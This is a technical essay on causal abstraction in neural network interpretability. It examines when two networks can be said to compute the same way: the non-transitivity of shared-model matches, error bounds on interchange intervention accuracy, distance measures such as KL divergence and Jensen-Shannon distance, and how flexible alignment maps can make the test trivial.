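For the digit task, the equivalent model takes x, y and z and outputs their sum, with no intermediate variable. Every network that adds the digits correctly matches this model, including one that has memorised all 1,000 answers.

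The same paper makes a related point about LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a network by fitting a simpler model to its answers. Two networks with identical behaviour get the same explanation, whatever their internals, so these methods can't show whether two accurate networks work differently. Advocates often present ignoring the internals as a benefit, because it lets the methods work on any network.

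### Matching one fixed model and matching some model

A third network, the right-sum network, has a hidden layer that holds x and y + z. It matches model B exactly but not model A, because the inputs (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) put the layer into the same state but have different values of x + y.

| Network | Hidden layer holds | Matches A? | Matches B? | Matches the model with no intermediate variable? |
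|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-sum | x + y and z | yes | no | yes |
| Separate-digit | x, y and z | yes | yes | yes |
| Right-sum | x and y + z | no | yes | yes |

If a researcher fixes the shared model A in advance, the relation "both match A" is transitive. If the first and second networks both match A, and the second and third do too, then so do the first and third.

But people who say that two networks work in the same way often mean, more loosely, that some informative model matches both. This relation is not transitive. The left-sum and separate-digit networks share model A, and the separate-digit and right-sum networks share model B, but the left-sum and right-sum networks share no informative model at this layer.

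The state of the left-sum layer doesn't change when one unit moves between x and y, as in the step from (1,2,3) to (0,3,3). The state of the right-sum layer doesn't change when one unit moves between y and z. Anything that both layers hold must stay the same under both kinds of move. These moves can turn any three digits into any other three with the same total, so the layers share only the total and whatever follows from it. A model that both networks match here therefore cannot include x + y, y + z or any single digit.

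Suppose a lab compares each new network with the one before it, using whichever high-level causal model fits that pair best. Every comparison could succeed even though the first and last networks share nothing except their answers.

Beckers (2021) describes a similar pattern in *Equivalent Causal Models*, which examines when two causal models with partly different variables are equivalent with regard to the variables they share. Part of the answer is structural equivalence, which requires the models to agree on which values of the shared variables depend on which others. This relation is transitive if one fixes the set of shared variables in advance, but not if one judges each pair of models by whatever variables that pair has in common.

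### Trained networks with many perfect matches

The separate-digit network is an invented example, so it leaves open whether trained networks have a single correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check, for each input, whether it is true while the other is false. They counted 56 formulas for XOR within the depth they allowed, and tested two candidate algorithms on the trained network. For each algorithm, they searched through sets of neurons and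 ways of reading the activations as 0 or 1, looking for mappings with an IIA of 100%.

Both algorithms matched perfectly. The search found 159 perfect minimal mappings in all, where "minimal" excludes any mapping that covers only part of what another covers.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and then asked which logical steps the neurons in each circuit could represent. They found 85 perfectly accurate circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

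They then trained many more networks on two-input logic gates, with hidden layers two to five neurons wide. The median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 in the narrowest networks to 3,700 in the widest. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

The researchers could not search a large network in this way, but they did train a bigger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests that size does not remove the ambiguity, although the evidence concerns circuits rather than matches with a given algorithm.

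The large counts somewhat overstate the problem for comparing networks. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. If one algorithm fits a network in fifty places, a researcher asking which algorithm the network runs still gets one answer. The more important finding is that two different algorithms fitted the same network. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added in training, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, and a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. The digit task has a million pairs, which rule out model B for the left-sum network. But they do not rule out either program for the separate-digit network, so a larger task does not guarantee a unique match.

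The verdict on whether two networks are equivalent can therefore depend on which model the researcher uses. If two researchers correctly test the left-sum and separate-digit networks, the one using model A will report that the networks match, and the one using model B will report that they differ.

Preferring the simpler model doesn't help to choose between A and B, since each has one intermediate variable and two additions. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity was not enough to pick out one explanation in their experiments, and they note that researchers have no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test. Comparing the two networks directly with each other would avoid that choice.

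### Sameness at a level of description

A good reply is that things are always the same or different at some level of description. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when one kind of state or process occurs in systems that differ in their details. For example, two calculators can run the same algorithm on different chips.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general procedure for training a network by adjusting its weights in small steps. Adam is a more specific version that chooses the steps in a particular way, and anyone using Adam must also set details such as the learning rate. Two labs could both use stochastic gradient descent while only one uses Adam, so whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include when describing it.

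Under the paper's definition, a system implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from a permitted class. The definition allows a system to implement more than one program. The separate-digit network implements both A and B. These two claims don't contradict each other because they are about how the network responds to certain manipulations, not which addition it performs first.

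Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Having several explanations may do no harm if we only want them for prediction and control.

I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the conclusion. Two exact matches with A now show that both networks can be predicted and controlled through A's variables. They don't show that the networks are alike in ways that A leaves out, and the person who wanted to retrain them on x − y + z needed to know about one of those ways.

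Beckers's account also makes equivalence relative, in this case to a chosen set of variables. One of its requirements, functional equivalence, is that the same values guarantee the same results in both models. If the chosen variables are x, y, z and the total, the left-sum and separate-digit networks meet this requirement, because in both networks the three digits together guarantee the total and no smaller set of digits does. The right-sum network meets it too, so comparing networks on these variables doesn't show the order of the additions.

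A more informative comparison would add x + y to the set. In the left-sum network, x + y is the value of a single neuron, but in the separate-digit network it is spread over two neurons, so the networks don't share this variable until a researcher supplies a translation. Beckers leaves equivalence across such translations to future work.

Where the definition does apply, it can be stricter than a test based on swaps. In a simplified version of one of Beckers's examples, with the variables renamed, one alarm sounds if there is smoke or heat. Another has a sensor that fires if there is smoke but no heat, and the alarm sounds if the sensor fires or there is heat. The two alarms respond identically however smoke and heat are set. Beckers still denies that they are equivalent, because smoke directly guarantees the sound in the first alarm, whatever the heat, but has no effect on the sound in the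 second when there is also heat. IIA compares only outputs after interventions on the variables that the shared model names, so it would not detect this kind of difference.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a case that is even harder to reconcile with the idea that an exact match reveals a network's method. The case is a circuit for the pair-matching task, which the natural program solves by checking each pair and comparing the results. The circuit has two intermediate variables. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. The circuit outputs the second variable and never uses the first.

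This circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but one can work this out by comparing the two variables it does have. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is True, the second pair must also match. Re-expressing the variables this way loses no information, and it makes the natural program an exact abstraction of the circuit.

The paper accepts that the circuit implements the program, provided that this translation is in the permitted class. But it grants that many people will feel that the circuit doesn't really work this way, and attributes this to what they expect from a good explanation. For example, they expect it to guide them in new cases, such as arrows in place of faces. To handle arrows, a system that checks each pair separately needs only a way to tell whether two arrows match. The circuit computes its answer from all four objects at once,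 so it has no separate check on the second pair to replace.

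## If both networks match only approximately, how far apart can they be?

Two networks that match model A only approximately may disagree on some swaps. Two scores of 90% limit how often the networks can differ, but don't show whether they depart from model A on the same swaps.

### Adding the error rates

Suppose a researcher makes the same swap in both networks, using the same base, source and variable of the shared model, but each network's own alignment map. The networks' direct agreement is the share of these swaps on which they give the same output, whether or not that output matches the shared model's prediction.

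Let $e_1$ be the share of swaps on which network 1 differs from the shared model, and $e_2$ the share on which network 2 does. Each is 1 minus that network's IIA. If the networks give different outputs on some swap, they can't both be giving the predicted output, so at least one of them is in error. Every disagreement between them is therefore an error by one or the other, and there are at most $e_1 + e_2$ of those. There is also a limit in the other direction. Where exactly one network errs, the two must differ, and this happens on at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ of the swaps. So

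$$1 - (e_1 + e_2) \;\le\; \text{direct agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |e_1 - e_2|.$$

If two networks each match the high-level model on 90% of swaps, they agree with each other on between 80% and 100% of them. Out of 100 swaps, network 1 might fail on the first ten and network 2 on the next ten, so that they differ on 20. Or both might give the same wrong answers on the same ten, so that they never differ.

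If the task has yes-or-no answers and the networks' errors are independent, both networks are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of swaps and both are wrong on 1%. They also agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer, so they agree on 82% of swaps in total. In the digit task, the total can take 28 values, so two wrong answers may differ, and agreement falls between 81% and 82%. Errors are probably not independent in practice, because two networks trained on the same task may find the same inputs hard, but we can't tell from two IIA scores alone whether they are.

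How tightly agreement can be bounded depends on the scores, as the counting networks of Grant and colleagues illustrate. When items and responses were different tokens, the LSTM scored 0.99 for the running count and the GRU scored 0.95. If both scores came from the same swaps, the two networks agree on 94% to 96% of them. When items and responses shared one token, the scores were 0.96 and 0.37, so under the same assumption the networks agree on 33% to 41% of swaps. If both scores were 50%, agreement could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

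The bound holds no matter how each alignment map was found, so it can't detect a bad map. It covers only the networks' outputs on the tested swaps.

### Chains of comparisons

Errors add up when two comparisons share a network but use different models. Suppose one lab finds that networks 1 and 2 both score 90% against model A. Another lab finds that networks 2 and 3 both score 90% against a capped version of A, which also computes P = x + y but outputs 20 for any total above 20. Networks 1 and 2 then differ on at most 20% of swaps, and so do networks 2 and 3, so networks 1 and 3 could differ on up to 40%.

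Even this holds only if the two models' variables correspond, as they do for P here. If the second lab had used model B, which has no variable for x + y, a swap of P would have no counterpart and the chain would guarantee nothing. The chain also requires both labs to use the same alignment map for network 2. DAS fits a new map for each program, so the labs may have made different interventions on network 2 and given them the same name.

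A better method is to compare the two models directly. Model A and its capped version differ only when x′ + y′ + z exceeds 20, which happens on 8.4% of swaps. Network 1 differs from A on at most 10% of swaps, and network 3 differs from the capped model on at most 10%. Networks 1 and 3 therefore differ on at most 28.4% of swaps and agree on at least 71.6%. The comparison is easy because both models are small programs that anyone can run side by side, and it doesn't require network 2 or its maps.

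One could instead ignore the high-level causal model and call two networks equivalent whenever they agree directly at least 90% of the time. The example below applies this rule to three networks that answer yes or no under ten interventions.

| Intervention | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 to 10 | same answers | same answers | same answers |

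Networks 1 and 2 agree on nine of ten interventions, and so do networks 2 and 3. But networks 1 and 3 agree on eight, so they fail the cut-off, and the relation is not transitive. If each new network in a longer chain differs from the previous one on one further intervention, the eleventh disagrees with the first on all ten, although every neighbouring pair passes with 90% agreement.

The relation "both score at least 90% against model A" is transitive, as it is for exact matches, because the model is fixed. The guarantee is also the same for any two networks that pass, however many there are.

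Two networks that pass at 90% are guaranteed to agree on only 80% of interventions, though. Suppose the shared model's predictions are the same as network 2's answers in the table. The three networks then score 90%, 100% and 90%, so all of them pass, but networks 1 and 3 agree on only eight interventions out of ten. A pass mark can also separate networks that hardly differ. A network that scores 90% passes and one that scores 89% fails, yet they may agree on 99% of interventions, far more than the 80% guaranteed for two networks that pass.

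### When the bound does not apply

The sum $e_1 + e_2$ limits disagreement only if both error rates are measured on the same interventions. Suppose a researcher tests network 1 on swaps whose base has an even z, and network 2 on swaps whose base has an odd z. Each could score 100% on its own half and be wrong on every swap in the other half. The networks would then disagree on every swap.

Researchers often test a network only on inputs that it answers correctly, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT and the LSTM. Each network then gets its own list of inputs, and the bound applies only to swaps on both lists, with the error rates recomputed for those swaps. Drawing each network's swaps independently at random from the same population is less of a problem, because with 1,000 swaps per network, each score of 90% is uncertain by only about two percentage points either way.

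Averaging over variables can also hide complete disagreement on one of them. Suppose the shared model has five variables, and two networks each score 100% on four of them and 50% on the fifth. Both average 90%, and they agree on at least 80% of all swaps, but they may never agree on swaps of the fifth variable. If the dispute is about that variable, such as whether a network adds x and y first, the average is of little use. If two labs weight the variables differently, the bound fails even for average agreement.

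Good scores on single variables also don't guarantee a good score when a researcher swaps several at once. Suppose a network stores three copies of a digit and outputs the majority value. Swapping any one copy changes nothing, so a program in which no single copy matters will pass every test of one variable, but swapping two copies changes the network's answer. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, show that in general researchers cannot work out the error for a compound intervention from the errors for its parts, because each part comes from a differently altered model.

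### Average error and worst-case error

Even when the bound holds, it applies only to the average rate of agreement. Suppose network 1 fails exactly when the base has z = 0, and network 2 fails exactly when z = 9. Both score 90%, and they agree on 80% of swaps, but they never agree when the base ends in 0 or 9. A user whose numbers nearly all end in 0 would almost always get different answers from the two networks.

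If a new use makes no swap more than $k$ times as common as it was in the test, the two networks disagree on at most a fraction $k(e_1 + e_2)$ of swaps, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates in the test. If both networks score 90%, this limit reaches 100% when $k$ is 5.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, measured how hard such errors are to find. They used Tracr, which compiles a program into transformer weights, to build networks that rank the tokens in a sequence. They then compared each network with a program that is wrong only when the first token is the smallest, in which case it gives that token the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a sequence of 15 distinct tokens, this happens one time in 15, so the faulty program is still right on 93% of inputs.

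They calculate that detecting the error with 95% reliability takes about 2.5 interventions per token in the sequence, and the measured numbers followed this trend. The number of interventions needed to detect an error on a share $p$ of inputs is therefore proportional to $1/p$, regardless of the transformer's size. So someone who examined each failure would find this fault within a few dozen swaps, but would not find it from a 93% score alone.

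A stricter approach is to report the largest error rather than the average. The formal definition comes from Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, who start from the equation for exact abstraction and allow its two sides to differ. Let $d$ be a distance between states of the program. In the notation used above for exact abstraction, the program $H$ is an approximate abstraction of the network $L$, with error at most $\alpha$, if

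$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{i,\,b}\; d\Big(\tau\big(L_i(b)\big),\; H_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)\Big) \le \alpha.$$

The error is the largest gap between the two sides over every input $b$ and intervention $i$. Taking the minimum evaluates the program under the best translation of inputs, $\delta$. When the error is zero, the abstraction is exact.

IIA averages over swaps instead of taking the maximum error, and its distance records only whether two outputs match. With that distance, the worst case would be uninformative, since one failed swap gives the maximum error. The worst case becomes useful when the distance measures how far apart the outputs are. For digit sums, the natural choice is the difference between the network's total and the predicted one. A network whose totals are always one too high then has a worst-case error of 1 despite an IIA of 0%, while a network that is right on 99%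 of swaps and off by 20 on the rest has a worst-case error of 20 despite an IIA of 99%.

| | Always one too high | Right on 99%, off by 20 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0% | 99% |
| Average difference | 1 | 0.2 |
| Largest difference | 1 | 20 |

The second network does better on average but has the larger worst-case error. Worst-case errors also limit how far apart two networks can be on any swap, because the difference is at most the sum of their errors. If one network is always 1 too high and another always 1 too low, they are never more than 2 apart. Both have an IIA of zero, so the bound from IIA places no limit on their disagreement.

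Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure distance, because people care about different mistakes. Someone who studies height, for example, may not mind wrong predictions about gender. Beckers and colleagues also think judging a model by its worst case can be too strict. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average, but no heater with a fan does this. A model of room temperature shouldn't count as bad for failing in that case.

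Their remedy combines the two approaches. For each high-level intervention, they average the error over the ways of carrying it out, weighted by how likely each is, and over the background conditions. They then take the result for the worst high-level intervention. In the digit task, this means averaging the errors separately for each value of P, from 0 to 18, and reporting the largest average. A network that fails whenever P is set to 0, and only then, has an IIA of 99%, because only one source in a hundred has x and y both equal to 0. The combined measure would give it the maximum error.

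They offer another variant for people who mind only large mistakes. It measures the probability that the difference is at least $\beta$, again for the worst intervention. With $\beta = 5$, the network whose output is always one too high has zero error.

The reasons for using an average are mostly practical. A random sample can estimate an average, but it can't establish a maximum, since an untested swap might be the worst. If 1,000 random swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. Zennaro and colleagues use the worst case over combinations of variables, in small models whose variables take finitely many values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Méloux and colleagues use the average because it is easier to estimate, and 30 sampled interventions gave a stable score on most of their test systems.

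For two networks, I would expect most users to want the mixed measure, or at least a separate score for each kind of input.

 A sample is enough to estimate it, and common values of P can't outvote rare ones.

### Error measures that do not add up

The bound $e_1 + e_2$ relies on the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between the two networks is at most the sum of their distances from the shared model. The share of mismatched outputs satisfies this inequality, and so does the difference between totals. If the comparison also involves translating to a coarser model, the bound requires a further condition, because the translation may increase distances.

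Beckers and colleagues found that the error depends on the order of the steps. If a program is an exact abstraction of a network, and a second program is within $\alpha$ of the first, then the second program is within $\alpha$ of the network. But if the approximation happens at the level of the network and an exact abstraction follows, the error can grow to $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the translation stretches the distance between corresponding states. For example, totals that are always one too high are off by only 1/27 of the range, but after translation into odd and even, every answer is wrong. Measuring error by counting mismatches avoids this growth, since equal totals always have equal parities.

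Some popular measures break the triangle inequality itself. Language models output probabilities, so a researcher may want to compare whole distributions and not just the top answer. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which averages the log of the ratio between two probabilities, weighted by how often $p$ produces each outcome. Méloux and colleagues cite two groups that score causal abstractions with it.

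Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show how it can mislead. Their example is a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100, and a temperature from 1 to 100. In the full model M, the probability of temperature $n$ is proportional to

- $1/n^2$ if both units are at 100,
- $1/n^3$ if only the first unit is at 100,
- $1/100^n$ if the first unit is at any other setting.

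A simpler model M′ drops the influence of the second unit but otherwise stays as close to M as it can. A still simpler model M″ drops the influence of the first unit too. Rischel and Weichwald set both units to 100 and compare the predictions. The divergence is 0.22 from M to M′ and 0.39 from M′ to M″, so one might expect at most 0.61 for the two steps together. It is 1.52. The practical difference is large as well. M gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, M′ gives about 17%, and M″ about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01% for M″, which appears to be a slip, since its own definitions give about 1%.)

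This happens because the divergence from one model to another weights each temperature by how often the first model produces it. M″ makes temperatures of 4 and above about 100 times rarer than M′ does. M′ produces such temperatures only 3.5% of the time, so this factor of 100 adds 0.16 to the divergence from M′ to M″. M produces them 17% of the time, so the same factor adds 0.77 to the divergence from M to M″.

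The divergence of the whole can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is arbitrarily small. Rischel and Weichwald show this by constructing three distributions, starting from probabilities that shrink like $1/x^2$, $1/x^3$ and $1/2^x$. The log of the ratio of either of the first two to the third grows in proportion to $x$. These logs have a finite sum when weighted by $1/x^3$ but an infinite sum when weighted by $1/x^2$. Mixing the distributions in suitable proportions then makes the divergence of both steps as small as required, and cutting off the tail makes everything finite while leaving the total as large as required.

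Two networks can each have a small divergence from a shared model but a huge divergence from each other. Suppose the model gives some answer a probability of 1%. Network 1 has exactly the model's probabilities, while network 2 never gives that answer but keeps the relative probabilities of the others. The divergence from network 1 to the model is 0, from network 2 to the model it is about 0.01, and from network 1 to network 2 it is infinite. Yet the networks' probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point, so a huge divergence between two networks doesn't show that they are far apart.

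Rischel and Weichwald replace the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If a fair coin decides which of two models produces an outcome, this distance is the square root of the average information that the outcome gives about the coin flip. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. It obeys the triangle inequality, and further processing of the outcomes cannot increase it. Rischel and Weichwald use these two properties to prove that the error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their separate errors. The total variation distance, another standard measure, also has both properties. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The three measures compare as follows in the air conditioner example.

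| Measure | M to M′ | M′ to M″ | Sum of the steps | M to M″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Rischel and Weichwald see another advantage in an information measure. Researchers who use one don't have to decide how far apart two values of a newly invented high-level variable are, whereas the definition of Beckers and colleagues requires them to. But the measure treats all wrong answers alike, so a total that is off by 1 counts as much as one off by 20.

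Zennaro and colleagues also use the Jensen-Shannon distance, and they prove the triangle inequality for four related measures of abstraction error. Some measure how well the high-level model predicts the low-level one, and others measure how much detail is lost in going from the low-level model to the high-level one and back. The inequality still holds for the worst case over all interventions, because the largest sum of two errors can't exceed the sum of the largest errors. The combined error of two abstraction steps can also be smaller than the first step's error, since the coarser model may leave out what the first step got wrong.

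Average errors require one more assumption. Méloux and colleagues prove that their average error, measured by total variation, adds up across two steps if the distributions of interventions are compatible. Roughly, this means that translating the interventions used to test the first step must give the interventions used to test the second, in the same proportions.

For example, suppose a network in the digit task matches model A exactly, and a simplified version of A is wrong only when P is 9. A researcher who tests the simplified model against A by setting P to each value from 0 to 18 equally often finds an error of 1/19, or 5.3%. But ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so swaps from random inputs set P to 9 in 10% of cases. The errors of the two steps, 0% and 5.3%, then add up to less than the 10% error between the network and the simplified model. If the researcher draws P from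 random pairs of digits in both tests, the second step's error is 10% and the sum is correct.

Méloux and colleagues say that the 2023 measures do not preserve compositionality. This is hard to reconcile with the triangle inequality that Zennaro and colleagues prove, unless the remark is about compound interventions, for which the 2023 paper reports a failure.

In an extreme case, the second test may use interventions that the first never reaches. One of the controlled experiments by Méloux and colleagues has an intermediate variable with four possible values, 0 to 3, but ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. The correct program answers yes from 2 upwards and a faulty one answers yes from 1 upwards, so they differ only at 1. The programs always agree in a test that copies values from ordinary runs, but they differ in a quarter of trials in a test that sets all four values equally often. If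 one network's error rate comes from the first kind of test and the other network's comes from the second, the sum of the two rates is not an upper bound on how often the networks disagree in either test.

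## What happens when each network gets its own unrestricted alignment map?

The bound on disagreement uses both scores without accounting for how they were obtained. Each score describes a network together with its alignment map, and DAS fits the two maps separately, training each to produce the outputs that the shared model predicts. A flexible enough map can produce those outputs more or less by itself. Two networks may then both score 100% because DAS fitted both maps successfully, even if the networks have little in common.

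Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the alignment maps, a researcher can match almost any network that solves a task to any program that solves the same task.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions and has five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends.
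2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some pattern of activations makes the network give that output without a tie.
4. The network has room for the program. Each program variable can have its own neuron, in layers that respect the order of the program's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
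5. The network gives the right answer to every ordinary input.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. The third can fail in theory, because a language model's last layer may be too narrow for some tokens ever to be the top choice, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The fourth is easy to meet when the network is much larger than the program.

The second assumption is more surprising, because a network might be expected to discard information it doesn't need. A network loses information completely only if it gives two different inputs exactly the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights has zero probability of doing this if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two with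 the same activations.

The left-sum network violates this assumption because (1,2,3) and (2,1,3) put its hidden layer into the same state, so no map can match it to model B. But a small change to the network removes this barrier to a match. Suppose the first neuron holds x + y + 0.01x instead of x + y, and the network rounds the final total to the nearest whole number. The two inputs now give (3.01, 3) and (3.02, 3). The network still adds correctly because the extra amount is never more than 0.09.

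When a researcher swaps its first neuron, this trace network still matches model A exactly. No linear map can match it exactly to model B, because any weighted sum of the two neurons responds almost equally to x and y. Model B requires a swap that brings in the source's y and leaves x unchanged. With non-linear maps, however, the theorem applies.

### A map that contains the answers

Sutter and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the map. For the trace network and model B, which first computes Q = y + z, the construction goes as follows.

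1. Number the inputs, so that (1,2,3) is 123 and (4,5,7) is 457. The map sends the activations for each input to its number written twice, so (3.01, 3) becomes (123, 123). The first coordinate will stand for Q, and the second is left over.
2. Swap the first coordinate. With base (1,2,3) and source (4,5,7), this gives (457, 123). No input produces two different numbers, so the map is still free to translate this pair back into any activations that are not already taken.
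3. Model B predicts 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Choose activations that make the network output 13, such as 6.3 and 6.9, and let the map translate (457, 123) into those.

There are 999,000 such mixed pairs. Infinitely many activations lead to each total, so the map can give every mixed pair its own activation and stay invertible. The trace network now matches model B on all million swaps.

The general proof uses the same idea. It works even for an infinite list of inputs, because there are more real numbers than any list can hold. If the program's variables are in several layers, the proof builds the map one layer at a time and uses the spare coordinates to carry information forward.

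This only requires the network to have different activations for different inputs and to be capable of outputting any total. Whoever chose the activations had already done the addition that B prescribes. The same method would match the trace network to any other program that adds three digits.

The theorem establishes only that such a map exists. It doesn't show that gradient descent can find the map from a limited number of examples, or that a map fitted to some swaps will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the constructed map as a form of extreme overfitting. Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on what happens when researchers fit flexible maps to real networks.

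### Matching pairs with a small network

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the pair-matching experiment of Geiger and colleagues. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was more than 99% accurate. They compared three classes of map: whole neurons, the linear maps DAS normally uses, and reversible residual networks (RevNets). A RevNet can be run backwards because each step adds to one half of the numbers an amount computed from the other half, and subtracting the same amount undoes the step. They fitted the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others.

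With RevNets, the program that checks each pair separately had close to perfect IIA in every layer. It fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones with linear maps, as Geiger and colleagues had found. The linear result alone could suggest that the network has finished comparing the individual pairs by the third layer.

The same program also fitted randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. In their first layer, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%. Geiger and colleagues used only rotations in their control on untrained networks, so it provides little evidence about RevNets.

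For one program, whose only intermediate variable stores the first object, the score stayed near 50% even with RevNets. By the theorem, a suitable map should exist, at least if the inputs are limited to a list. To learn why they had not found it, Sutter and colleagues checked how well the RevNet scored on the swaps used to fit it. It scored no more than 55% with the full training set but over 99% with only 1,000 swaps, so it could memorise a small set but not a large one.

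The network contained the information needed to recover the first object, but it was hard to extract. In the third layer, the closest two inputs that agree on which pairs match were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest two that disagree. A map that recovers the first object has to distinguish inputs this close together.

### Naming the right person with language models

The second experiment used Pythia language models in four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on a task called indirect object identification. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must name Juana. The program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. If Kristi is the giver in the base and the first-named person is the giver in the source,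 the swap changes the program's answer from Juana to Kristi.

Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. But randomly initialised models of all four sizes matched the program perfectly with RevNet maps at the middle layer. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters also matched it, though less accurately than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

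The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. A network that gets an ordinary sentence wrong must also fail the swap in which that sentence is both base and source. But such pairs are rare in a random sample, and in other pairs the map has a lot of control over the state that the later layers receive. So a network can have nearly perfect IIA without being able to do the task.

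### What this does to a comparison

The 410-million-parameter model scores close to 100% against the same program before and after training. The two versions therefore count as solving the task in the same way under the five-step procedure, although the untrained one does not solve it at all. The bound on disagreement still holds, and the two versions agree on nearly every matched swap. They agree because each map steers its own network to the output that the program predicts.

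Checking ordinary accuracy first would exclude the untrained model, but it would not help with two accurate networks. For that case, Sutter and colleagues have an experiment in which the right verdict is fairly clear. The task is to output True if, out of three pairs of objects, the first two pairs both match or the last two both match. One program, And-Or-And, computes "the first and second pairs match" and "the second and third pairs match", and outputs True if either holds. The other, And-Or, computes "the second pair matches" and "the first or third pair matches", and outputs True if both hold. The two programs always give the same answer on ordinary inputs.

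They trained one network to follow each program. During training they made swaps in the second layer and adjusted the weights until the network's outputs matched its assigned program's. Both networks were over 99.9% accurate. They then froze the networks and fitted new maps, which had the following scores in the second layer.

| Maps allowed | Shared model | Network trained on And-Or-And | Network trained on And-Or | Verdict |
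|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | And-Or-And | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | different |
| Linear | And-Or | about 0.75 | about 1.00 | different |
| RevNet | And-Or-And | close to 1.00 | close to 1.00 | same |
| RevNet | And-Or | close to 1.00 | close to 1.00 | same |

Whether the two networks count as equivalent depends on the map class, whichever program serves as the shared model. The RevNet scores also suggest that the first network kept information its own program, And-Or-And, doesn't need, much as the trace network keeps its 0.01x. If neither the first nor the third pair matches, both variables of And-Or-And are False whether or not the second pair matches. And-Or treats those two cases differently, so a map can match it reliably only if the network's activations still distinguish them.

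### Restricting the maps

Flexible alignment maps make the test trivial, but restricting them requires an assumption about how networks store information. Going back to linear maps, the obvious remedy, could miss a variable that a network uses but stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Researchers disagree about how often the assumption fails. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and they count both as non-linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* instead treats the circles as linear features with more than one dimension. It reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do.

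The test can't easily settle this dispute, because a researcher has to choose the map class before running it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps fitted better as the model got better at the task, while an eight-layer RevNet map fitted almost perfectly throughout the model's training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis in this case, but that they can't formally justify it.

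Researchers had a similar argument about probes, the models that read information off activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network has, while a complex one may learn to compute the answer itself. Researchers proposed several ways to deal with this, but none settled the argument. As Sutter and colleagues recount, some proposed controls for how much a probe can memorise, and others proposed measuring accuracy and complexity together or measuring how short a description of the probe and its errors can be.

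A powerful probe can compute a variable itself rather than read it from the network. Interventions were supposed to avoid this problem by testing what a network uses and not just what it contains. They do avoid it when researchers intervene on whole neurons, because there is no map to fit. But a similar problem arises when researchers fit a powerful alignment map, because the map can compute the answer the causal model predicts and find activations that make the network produce it.

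### Accepting the result

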